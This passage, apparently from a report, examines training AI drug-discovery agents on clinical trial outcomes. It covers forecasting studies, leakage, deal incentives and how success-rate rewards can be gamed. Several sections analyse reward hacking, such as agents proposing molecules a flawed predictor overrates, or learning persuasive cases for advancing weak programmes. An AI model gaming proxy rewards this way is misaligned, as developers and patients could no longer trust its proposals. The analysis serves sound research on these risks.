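Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, prevent this kind of leakage by training agents on events that have not happened yet. Their questions concern everyday events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day. The system repeats the same steps every day:

1. At 20:00, software collects questions from 72 websites, filters them and keeps 500.
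2. The agent makes four attempts at each question, searching the web at least once each time, and ends each attempt with a probability p. The software stores every search, the pages it returned and the forecast.
3. The system waits until 20:30 the next day.
4. A program looks up each result and records z = 1 if the event happened and z = 0 if it did not. It drops questions that have no result yet.
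5. The software adds a reward of −(p − z)² to each stored attempt, or −1 if the agent gave no valid probability.
6. GRPO compares the four attempts and updates the model. The update covers only what the agent wrote, not the text that its searches returned.

Suppose the agent uses this method on a clinical trial and forecasts success at 20%, 30%, 40% and 70% in its four attempts. If the trial fails, the rewards are −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.49, with a mean of −0.195. Training then makes the 20% forecast more likely, even if the true chance of success was 40%. A single result always favours the forecast closest to the outcome. The agent learns sensible probabilities only because successes and failures push its forecasts in opposite directions over many similar questions.

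Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models in FutureWorld for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved on a fixed set of 500 questions, though Han and colleagues show the gains only in graphs. The trained agents sometimes outscored GPT-5.4 with web search on a separate daily test, but that test lasted only five days and had at most 50 questions a day. The agents could visit betting sites, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy market prices.

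A developer does not always have to wait for new results, because past events can serve as forecasting questions if they happened after the model's training data end. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151. The trained model's score comes from combining seven forecasts, which may account for part of the gain.

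In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a larger improvement from only 5,120 training questions, most likely partly because they started with a stronger model, which had 32 billion parameters. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so combining forecasts explains little of this gain. The events resolved within days or weeks, and the developers trained the model after all the results were known, using only news from before each forecast date.

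Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, reports a similar result for a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Training on about 10,000 questions raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 is the score for answering 50% every time and 100 is perfect. The trained model scored slightly higher than the leading general models in the comparison. However, the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran until December 2025, so the model could have learned from some of them about events that settled the test questions.

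These projects also found problems that a trial-forecasting system would share. One is that standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 99%. The 99% forecast's Brier penalty is about 0.01 lower if the event happens and 0.17 higher if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast does better on average. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the better one and −1 for the worse. The 99% forecast then gets the +1 nine times out of ten, which pushes the model towards certainty.

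Turtel and colleagues observed this drift in their 2025 experiments. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the answers.

Leakage during training can harm a model's forecasting as well as inflate its test score. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles and removed wording that gave away the answers. When they left those hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to rely on them. A trial's final enrolment figure is the same kind of hint, so a developer should train on the version of the registry record that existed before the result.

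### What changes when results take years

Clinical trials produce results much more slowly than FutureWorld's daily training cycle uses them. On average, 35.65% of FutureWorld's 500 daily questions have no result after a day, which leaves about 320 for training. At the rate BioWorld counted in May 2026, there would be about 2,000 Phase II and Phase III readouts a year, many without a clear yes-or-no answer. FutureWorld gets that many results in less than a week. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the trial-forecasting method DeepImagine, analysed 14,451 recent Phase II and III drug trials with posted results, a number FutureWorld would reach in about 45 days.

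A long wait delays rewards but does not by itself reduce their number. If an agent forecasts new trials every day and each takes two years, results will arrive steadily after the first two years, but each will apply to an answer written by the model as it was two years earlier. The training software could correct for this by weighting each answer by the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. But if an answer has 1,000 words or word fragments and the current model is 1% less likely to produce each one, the weight is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the answer would have almost no effect on training.

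A better method is to store the information available at the time of the forecast and ask the current model the question again, as Future-as-Label does with dated news. The answer then comes from the model in training, but the trial's result must still be newer than that model's training data. For Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026, a developer working in December 2026 would have about six months of readouts, or roughly 1,000 at BioWorld's May rate. When a newer model replaces it, the developer has to discard the readouts that may appear in the new model's training data, so the supply of usable readouts never grows very large, however long the developer collects results.

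A thousand trials are enough to correct a model's general optimism but not to teach it much about particular kinds of drugs. Suppose 7% of the drugs have good genetic support, which raises their success rate from 27% to 40%. Only 70 drugs would have that support, and the 95% margin of error around their success rate would be about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the 13-point effect. Genetic support is among the best predictors available, so the model would learn even less about weaker ones.

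Models can learn more from each trial if the questions are more detailed. Chandak and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no question often rewards faulty reasoning, since a guess is right about half the time. Asking for the size of a drug's effect makes a lucky correct answer less likely. Zheng and colleagues trained DeepImagine on comparisons within trials, such as how one measure changed when another was known, or how two treatment groups differed. They got about 139,000 comparisons from 14,000 trials, or about ten per trial. But comparisons within a trial share the same drug and often the same patients. If their pairwise correlation is 0.5, ten of them provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones.

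FutureWorld drops late results, which would also cause bias because sponsors publish successful trials sooner. If 40 of 100 trials succeed, and sponsors report 90% of the successes and 60% of the failures by the deadline, the model trains on 36 successes and 36 failures and learns to predict a 50% success rate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that dropping late results wastes useful feedback, and they leave longer delays as an open problem. For trials, the software should keep each question open until the result appears, and treat a long delay as weak evidence of failure in the meantime.

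### Using a predictor as the reward

Trial results take years, which is too long to wait for each reward when training an agent to propose new drugs. A predictor trained on past trials can score each proposal immediately. This seems more objective than using Owkin's panel of AI judges, because the predictor learns from real results. However, its prediction about an untested drug is still a proxy, and an agent can find proposals that the predictor scores too highly.

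The predictor may rely on features that have little to do with whether a drug works. Purdue Data Mine (2026) presented a model that predicts whether companies will continue or stop developing drugs, based on 93 trials, apparently all in cancer. Its strongest predictors of success were being a small molecule and having a high molecular weight. These patterns may be real in such a small sample, but an agent rewarded by this model could raise its score just by proposing heavier molecules.

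In *ClinicalReTrial*, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a complete system of this kind, though it redesigns trials rather than choosing drugs. They trained predictors on past trials to estimate the risk of failure from poor enrolment, safety problems or lack of efficacy. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini then proposed changes to the eligibility rules, doses and endpoints of 60 failed trials. The reward was the increase in the predicted chance of success. The agent's weights stayed the same, but the software stored high-scoring changes and used them in later prompts.

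After the redesign, 34 of the 60 trials (56.7%) passed the predictors' thresholds for success, and the average predicted chance of success rose from 70.5% to 77.9%. All of these trials had failed in reality, so the starting average of 70.5% casts doubt on the predictors. Their AUCs were only 0.66 to 0.75, and the agent could try thousands of combinations of changes, so many of the apparent improvements may be prediction errors.

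To check for this, Xing and colleagues rescored the designs with HINT, an older predictor not used in the search. The average gain was almost the same, 6.8 percentage points instead of 7.4, but the gain on safety shrank from 6.1 points to 1.7. They interpret this as support for the direction of the changes, not as proof of clinical benefit. Even that interpretation may be too strong, because HINT's AUC on the same three kinds of failure was only 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. HINT also used the same kinds of data as the first predictor, so the two could easily make the same mistakes.

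Comparisons with real redesigns are more persuasive, since they don't depend on a predictor. A 2006 diabetes trial of liraglutide failed to enrol enough patients. In a later, successful trial, the same company required patients to be on stable insulin treatment and measured the result after 26 weeks instead of 260. The agent also proposed requiring stable insulin doses and using shorter milestones. But the successful trial's results came out in 2015, so they may have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data. Xing and colleagues restricted the agent's literature searches by date, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

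A developer can retrain the predictor as new results arrive. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this process in language models trained on simulated human preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected ratings of the latest model's answers, retrained the predictor of those ratings, and then trained the model to score well on it. The gap between predicted and actual quality tended to shrink, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Combining the data from every round worked much better than using only the latest round's. Restarting from the original model each time was also safer, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

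Drug developers could adopt both practices, but they can't collect the same kind of data. Wolf and colleagues got ratings for 1,000 prompts in each round, all on answers from the latest model. Most new trial readouts are for drugs that other people chose. These readouts correct the predictor in the areas where those people worked, but its worst errors are likely to be among the unusual proposals that an agent has learned to favour. According to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026), only a few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. Even the broadest count averages about two per company.

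Trial results correct a predictor's errors slowly, even when the drugs it misjudges reach trials. Suppose a predictor gives a family of drugs a 60% chance of success, with as much confidence as if it had seen 20 trials, but the true chance is 10%. After ten trials with one success, the estimate falls to (12 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 43%. Ten companies or research teams would have paid for trials, and the estimate would still be more than four times the true chance. Laboratory tests on the agent's highest-scoring proposals would find some of these errors much sooner, particularly where the drugs do not act on their targets.

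### From forecasting to choosing

A model can learn to forecast trials well without learning to choose better drugs. Suppose 40 of 100 trials on familiar targets succeed, and 10 of 100 trials on untried targets do. A model that forecasts 40% for every familiar target and 10% for every untried one has an AUC of 0.70, close to the scores of DrugReasoner and of Claude Opus 5.5 on Fezzi's later trials. But because it gives every untried target the same forecast, it can't identify which of them will work, which is what a company looking for new medicines most wants to know.

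If a developer uses those forecasts to reward proposals, the agent will learn to avoid untried biology. This could be a bad choice even commercially. If a success on an untried target is worth ten times as much as another drug for a familiar one, untried targets are worth 0.10 × 10 = 1 on average, compared with 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 for familiar targets. A developer can reduce the bias by measuring the AUC separately for familiar and untried targets, and by rewarding each proposal only for doing better than others for the same kind of target.

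The model's forecasts also affect which trial results it is later trained on. Suppose a company tests only drugs with a forecast above 10%. If its model gives a new class of drugs a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 15%, the company never tests them and gets no results that could correct the model. Other companies' trials may correct the mistake, but not if those companies use similar models. A company could set aside part of its budget to test drugs that its model rates poorly but that its scientists can defend on other grounds.

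Formation Bio, a company that acquires and develops drugs, already uses forecasts to decide which ones to pursue. Its *Introducing Delphi* describes a system in which several agents gather evidence about a drug's target, safety and earlier trials, and another combines it into a probability of meeting the primary endpoint. The company can also vary the disease or trial design to see how the forecast changes. It dates and stores each forecast before the readout and doesn't alter it afterwards, which protects well against leakage. Delphi correctly predicted success for abdakibart, an antibody for the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa, but the company doesn't report Delphi's overall accuracy.

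In another case, Delphi found evidence that a trial would succeed but gave too much weight to general scepticism about the drug. A model that has learned how often unusual ideas fail is likely to make this mistake. Formation Bio is now adding a step to identify what would have to be true for the less likely result to occur. It is also working on ways to update Delphi as new readouts arrive.

There appears to be no published case of a developer updating an AI agent on the trial result of a drug the agent proposed. Insilico could try this with the software it used for its lung drug, rentosertib, when the Phase III results arrive, but GRPO could not use the result in the ordinary way. A company that considers four candidates usually tests only one, so there are no rewards from the other three to compare with its result. The developer would have to compare the result with an expected success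 rate for similar drugs instead. If that rate were 28%, for example, a success would score 0.72 and a failure −0.28. Rewards after each phase would provide more feedback, but they would all concern one drug, which the agent may have taken thousands of steps to find.

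## Payments and company targets tied to clinical success

Drug companies have long paid partners partly by results, and they now sign the same kinds of contract with companies that use AI to design molecules. A single trial result can determine whether a company gets paid, though it is too little data to train a model on. The money goes to the company, so it changes an agent only if the company builds, trains or supervises the agent differently in response.

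### What a drug deal pays for

A company that licenses a molecule usually pays an upfront fee on signing, milestone payments when the project reaches specified stages, and royalties as a percentage of sales. The table shows the upfront fee and milestones in an invented contract with a headline value of 100. It assumes that 70% of candidates reach human trials, that those candidates then succeed at Norstella's industry rates, and that half of approved drugs reach the sales target. The last column shows each amount multiplied by the probability that it is paid and discounted by 10% a year.

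| Payment | Amount | What has to happen | Chance | Years away | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront fee | 4 | The companies sign | 100% | 0 | 4.0 |
| First human dose | 2 | A volunteer takes the drug | 70% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Start of Phase II | 4 | The drug gets through Phase I | 33% | 3 | 1.0 |
| Start of Phase III | 10 | The drug gets through Phase II | 9% | 6 | 0.5 |
| Approval | 20 | A regulator decides that the benefits outweigh the harms | 5% | 10 | 0.4 |
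| Sales target | 60 | Enough patients use the drug at a high enough price | 2% | 14 | 0.4 |

The contract is worth about 7.4 today. The first three payments make up 83% of that but only 10% of the headline value. All three are due before anyone has good evidence that the drug works. The payment for a first human dose rewards activity, since a company can earn it by starting a trial of a useless drug.

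Royalties depend on sales, which reflect price, marketing and competition as well as benefit to patients. Equity can pay even earlier than milestones, because a company's shares rise when investors expect success. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, although very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

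At the other extreme, a company could agree to take nothing unless its drug succeeds. A payment of 100 due in ten years, with a 10% chance of success and 10% discounting, is worth

100 × 0.10 / 1.10^10 ≈ 3.9

today. If better science raised the chance of success to 12%, the payment would be worth only about 0.8 more, so the company would have little financial reason to spend more than that on the improvement.

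Success-only payments are also an expensive way to pay a small company. If its investors want a return of 20% a year, the same promise is worth only 1.6 to them, while a large buyer that discounts at 8% would count it as a cost of 4.6. Deferring payment makes more sense when the seller knows more about the drug than the buyer. Suppose the buyer offers a choice between 5 now and 100 on success, and sellers discount at 10%. A seller that knows its drug has a 20% chance would take the success payment, worth 7.7, while one whose drug has a 10% chance would take the cash.

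### Insilico's deals with Lilly and Hygtia

Under a March 2026 agreement, Eli Lilly pays Insilico Medicine $115 million up front, about 4% of a possible $2.75 billion. Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to develop and sell the drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). Insilico would receive the other $2.635 billion for meeting development, regulatory and commercial milestones, plus royalties. The companies published no breakdown of the milestones (BioSpace, *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B*), so the share that depends on clinical success is unknown.

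If the milestones followed the pattern in the table, they would be worth about $93 million today. If they all depended on approval in ten years, they would be worth about $47 million. Excluding royalties, the upfront fee is more than half of the deal's expected value in both cases.

Lilly had already licensed Insilico's software in 2023 and signed a $100 million partnership with the company in November 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico's AI tech*. The prospect of another contract gives a supplier a reason to do good work, and a new contract comes much sooner than a royalty. But three years is too short for drugs from the first contract to finish trials, so Lilly must have based its decision to sign again mostly on evidence available before then.

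Small upfront fees are common in the industry. AstraZeneca's agreement with the Chinese company CSPC, for example, pays $110 million up front out of a possible $5.33 billion, or 2% (虎嗅网, *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业*, 2026). Incyte's expanded deal with Genesis, an AI drug-design company, offers more than $232 million in milestone payments per programme, plus royalties (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). With terms like these, a supplier can increase its possible income by starting more programmes as well as by choosing better ones.

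The incentive also depends on who controls the step that triggers a payment. Lilly holds the development rights, so it presumably decides when to start each trial, and it has little reason to test a weak drug when doing so would mean owing Insilico a milestone payment. Insilico has more control under its January 2026 agreement with Hygtia Therapeutics. Each company holds half the worldwide rights to ISM8969, a pill that Insilico will first test in Parkinson's disease. Insilico runs Phase I and Hygtia then takes over, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Insilico agrees on $66M deal to split rights for preclinical NLRP3 inhibitor* reports that Hygtia pays $10 million up front and up to $56 million in milestones.

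A milestone payment from Hygtia for the first human dose would reward activity, and Insilico could trigger it itself. Insilico's half share of the drug is a better incentive because it becomes worthless if the drug fails after the handover. Payments due years later also depend on the payer staying in business, and Hygtia was five months old when it signed. If a company has a 10% chance of closing each year, a payment due in ten years loses about two-thirds of its expected value.

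### How AI developers charge

Developers of general AI models mostly charge for use. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists OpenAI's sources of income as subscriptions, advertising, commerce and usage fees. Friar, the company's finance chief, writes that spending by business customers grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but those customers pay for the text a model processes whether or not it helps them. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst similarly describes Anthropic's income as growing when customers run more agents for more steps. Under this pricing, an agent that writes a thousand poor proposals earns its developer more than one that writes ten good ones, at least until the customer notices the poor quality.

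Friar expects this to change. She writes that as AI moves into drug discovery and other sciences, licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing will "share in the value created". She has also suggested that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug or a share of its profits, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. After some users feared that OpenAI would claim their discoveries, its executive Kevin Weil clarified that any such deal would be a custom agreement with a company and that "that's not something we're doing today", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

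According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 3 February 2026 that OpenAI might cover a drug company's cost of using its models in exchange for a royalty. The article adds that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

Suppose OpenAI gave a drug company $5 million of free model use in exchange for 1% of sales, and each approved drug had sales of $1 billion a year for ten years. With the chances and timing in the table, the royalty would be worth about $1.1 million per candidate today, so OpenAI would need about five candidates to break even on average. But there would be a 79% chance that none of the five won approval. With 100 candidates from many companies, that chance would fall below 1%. A large AI developer can therefore bear this risk much more easily than a small drug company.

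But the royalty would have little influence on how OpenAI trains its models. One successful drug would bring in $10 million a year, less than 0.05% of the more than $20 billion in annualised revenue that Friar reports for 2025.

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, expects drug companies to refuse the proposal. He argues that trials are the bottleneck, so the offer is like giving Stephen King free word-processing software in exchange for a share of his next book. The comparison is fair for a model that summarises papers, but less so for an agent that picks the drug target. Albergotti also writes that AI-designed drugs are no more likely to win approval, but too few have completed Phase III for anyone to know. Even so, model use is a small part of the cost of developing a drug, so most companies could pay for it in cash instead of giving up a royalty.

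A drug company could instead compensate an AI developer partly with data. According to 虎嗅网, large drug companies' scarcest assets include their unpublished records of failed projects. These records would help the developer correct for the bias towards success in published research, and the developer could use them years before receiving a royalty.

AI developers can also own drugs. In 2026 Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million in stock, and the one-person company Mithril Medicine (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). Mithril's muscular dystrophy programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects (Dogum, *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*). Anthropic can learn from every result of these projects, including failures that another company might keep secret. But paying Coefficient's owners in stock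 gives them only a weak incentive to find good drugs, since a single drug will hardly move Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic plans to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable and to concentrate on the stages before human trials, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Profit can't be much of a reward for curing those diseases, so if Anthropic wants its researchers to aim for clinical success, it will have to build that into their targets and track the drugs after other organisations take them into trials.

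### AstraZeneca's move away from counting candidates

AstraZeneca is the best-known example of a drug company changing its internal goals. Its researchers reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). The review *In Vitro Cancer Models* summarises the paper as finding that volume-based goals seemed to have hurt results by drawing attention away from the biology of the drug target. Weak candidates count towards such goals, and the cost of their failure falls on someone else's budget years later.

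The company replaced this approach with its 5R framework, under which it checks whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The 2014 review named a sixth factor, the right culture, in which people look for the truth about a drug instead of reasons to advance it. The share of candidates that got from nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018).

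That is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from the new targets. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, chose patients and tested safety. The figures come from the company's own researchers, and there was no comparison group. Companies also tend to reform after an unusually bad period, when results would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Few drugs could go from nomination to the end of Phase III within either period, so the percentages presumably combine results from different drugs at different stages.

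A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. A company that takes 100 candidates forward and succeeds with 4% gets four drugs, about the same as one that takes 20 forward and succeeds with 19%. The higher rate is still worthwhile, because the second company spends much less on failures and exposes fewer people to drugs that don't work.

An AI company can repeat AstraZeneca's earlier mistake much faster, because agents can produce extra candidates at almost no cost. The five questions are useful when a team has to run experiments to answer them, such as measuring whether the drug reaches the right tissue, before it nominates a molecule. Using the questions as another AI-judged score would not be enough to prevent the mistake.

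### Why weak drugs survive

Even a company with sensible targets may find it hard to stop developing a drug. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established companies with young ones that had not yet developed a successful drug. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs had worse Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

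Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers at the young companies were reluctant to abandon their only promising drug. If these companies had just had worse drugs, they should have dropped more of them after Phase I. The pattern was also stronger in young companies with plenty of cash, which supports the reluctance explanation because a company short of money has to stop sooner.

Many AI drug companies are also young and well funded, so the same reluctance may explain part of their high Phase I success rates. But the study covers one disease area and an older generation of companies, so the effect may be larger or smaller now.

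Large companies also struggle to drop weak drugs. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses the biases and incentives that keep failing projects going. People become attached to a project, give too much weight to what they have already spent, and may gain more from moving a drug forward than from showing early that it won't work. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens.

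A language model has no career to protect, but if a developer rewards an agent whenever a programme advances, the agent will learn to write persuasive cases for advancing it. A separate agent, scored on its forecasts and its decisions to stop programmes, could review those cases. The reviewer's score should not depend on any payment for reaching the next stage.

### Paying for early failure

Paying only for quick successes can also discourage new methods. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one that is probably worse but might be much better. The best contract for encouraging the worker to try new methods tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success.

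Suppose a team gets two attempts. The familiar method works 40% of the time. The new method has a 3 in 8 chance of being sound. If it is sound, it works 80% of the time, and otherwise it never works, so its chance of success on the first attempt is 30%. A team that tries the new method first uses it again if it works and goes back to the familiar method if it fails. The table gives the team's average reward.

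| What the team is rewarded for | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Each success | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Each success, but the project ends if the first attempt fails | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Success on the second attempt only | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Trying the new method produces slightly more successes overall, but a team that loses its funding after one failure is better off avoiding it. An AI drug company that can afford only one trial is in this position. Its investors may push it towards familiar targets, in addition to the preference for short trials that Budish and colleagues found.

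A buyer could reduce this pressure by committing to several projects at the start. It could also pay the first-dose milestone if the company instead produces convincing evidence that the drug should not enter trials. The company would then lose nothing by stopping early. The buyer would need to limit the number of projects, or the company could collect payments for abandoning drugs it never expected to work.

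Unlike Manso's workers, a model doesn't respond to the risk of losing its job, but the same arithmetic applies to training. If a developer rewards each attempt separately, GRPO will favour the familiar method, because its 40% chance of success is higher than the new method's 30%. Rewarding the total over both attempts would favour trying the new method. This is practical for laboratory tests that take weeks, but with clinical trials the second attempt might finish twenty years after the first began.

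### Rewarding only what can be measured

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why a bonus for one task can harm another. Suppose a research team divides its effort between nominating candidates, which its employer can count, and understanding the target, which the employer can't measure. In a simple version of their model, the best bonus rate for nominations is

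(B₁ − c × B₂) / (1 + r × v × (1 − c²))

B₁ is the value to the employer of extra effort on nominations, and B₂ is the value of extra effort on understanding the target. The term c, between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one task makes work on the other harder. The term r is the team's dislike of risk, and v is how much chance affects the count.

If B₁, B₂ and r × v are all 1 and the tasks don't compete (c = 0), the best rate is 0.5. If they compete strongly (c = 0.8), it falls to about 0.15. If understanding the target is also worth 1.25 times as much as nominations, the best rate is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed salary. AstraZeneca's experience with volume goals fits this result well, although it doesn't test the formula.

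The theory applies directly to contracts with AI companies. Nominating a candidate and dosing the first patient are easy to verify, so paying for them can draw effort away from checking whether the target matters in people. A buyer can reduce this harm by keeping those payments small and covering more of the supplier's basic research costs.

AI agents don't get tired or dislike risk, but their tasks still compete when they share a fixed budget of computation and experiments. Setting r to zero in the example with c = 0.8 and equal values gives a best rate of 0.2, compared with 1 for tasks that don't compete. The incentive model also assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus. The equivalent for an AI agent is the good behavior it learned earlier, which a KL penalty can help preserve while training rewards something else.

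Holmström and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer could do this with two agents. One would design molecules and receive a strong reward for results that a laboratory can confirm, such as binding to the target without being toxic to cells. The other would choose targets and receive a much weaker training reward and closer review by scientists until trial results arrive.

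## How rewards for trial success can be gamed

Trial results are a better guide to a drug's value than docking scores or AI judges, but people and AI agents can improve them without helping more patients. Suppose one agent proposes drugs that each have a 60% chance of giving patients a benefit of 1, while another proposes drugs with a 15% chance of a benefit of 10. On success rate, the first agent wins by four to one. Their expected benefits are

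0.60 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.15 × 10 = 1.5

so the second agent's drugs are worth two and a half times as much to patients.

### Ways to raise a success rate

The easiest way to get a high success rate is to copy drugs that already work or to choose diseases where trials usually succeed. An agent that switched to osteoporosis, where most Phase III trials succeed, would raise its success rate without getting better at finding drugs. Some copies are worth having, such as zasocitinib, which works much better than the older psoriasis pill that targets the same enzyme. But a successful copy counts just as much toward the success rate even if it is no better than the original.

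A drug that is no better than the existing treatment can still succeed in a trial that compares it with something weaker, such as a placebo. Suppose a new pill and the existing treatment each help 40% of patients, while a placebo helps 20%. In a trial with 100 patients per group, the new pill has an 88% chance of significantly beating the placebo, but only a 2.5% chance of significantly beating the existing treatment. Sponsors can often avoid the harder comparison. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, an article on how medical results hold up over time, notes that researchers never compare most treatments in a field head to head.

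A sponsor can also make a drug look better by choosing which patients to compare. For example, it can give everyone the drug for two weeks and then randomise only those who tolerated it. If 20% of patients drop out with side effects in those two weeks, the main comparison excludes them. Selecting patients who are likely to respond is good practice if doctors will prescribe the drug only to similar people, but the results are misleading if doctors will prescribe it to everyone.

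A company can also raise its success rate by dropping doubtful projects before they count toward it. Suppose 100 drugs are ready for Phase II and 28 of them would succeed. The company drops the 40 it doubts most, including 4 that would have worked. Its success rate rises from 28% to 40% (24 out of 60), but patients get four fewer drugs. Dropping the 40 may still have been right if their trials would have cost more than the four drugs were worth, but the success rate rises whether or not it was.

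Harm is easy to underreport even without lying. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 300 patients, so a small trial can make a dangerous drug look safe.

### How human researchers have bent outcomes

Researchers can also measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for signs of this in 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

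None of the earlier research teams had registered their trial before publishing it, whereas the later teams had all declared a primary outcome on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their primary outcome, so almost half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the measure afterwards.

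Publication date and registration coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less to add, and NHLBI became more involved in running the trials. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so tougher comparators do not explain the drop.

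The list of trials shows that 18 of the 25 later ones received their initial funding before 2000, so many probably registered after they had begun. Registration could still have limited what those researchers reported, but not how they designed the trial. Fewer of the later trials had a surrogate such as blood pressure or artery width as their primary outcome (4, compared with 16 of the earlier ones, by a rough count), but this explains little of the drop. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones succeeded and only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

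A success rate of 8% is low even for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. Some of NHLBI's later failures may be due to poor design. According to *Niacin Alternatives for Dyslipidemia*, AIM-HIGH tested the vitamin niacin but also gave some to its control group, which made any benefit harder to detect. Registration probably contributed to the fall in success rates, but the study of NHLBI trials can't show how much.

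One of the two later successes, SANDS, would have been a poor basis for a reward. In this trial of Native Americans with diabetes, the treatment improved the primary outcome, the thickness of an artery wall, but didn't reduce deaths or heart disease. The treated patients also had significantly more adverse events.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for switched outcomes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and accepted any change that the report declared. They found that 58 of the 67 reports (87%) needed a correction. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them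 as new.

These trials had planned an average of about 14 outcomes each. If 14 outcomes were independent, a useless drug would have a 30% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one of them. Real outcomes overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above the 2.5% for a single outcome.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 reports, and the journals published 23. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all of theirs, and both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome. This defence is weak because the average report included 5.4 unplanned outcomes. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that registry entries are often out of date and that setting outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". But Goldacre's team had used registry entries only when they could find no suitable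 protocol, and they accepted that researchers could change a bad plan if they declared the change.

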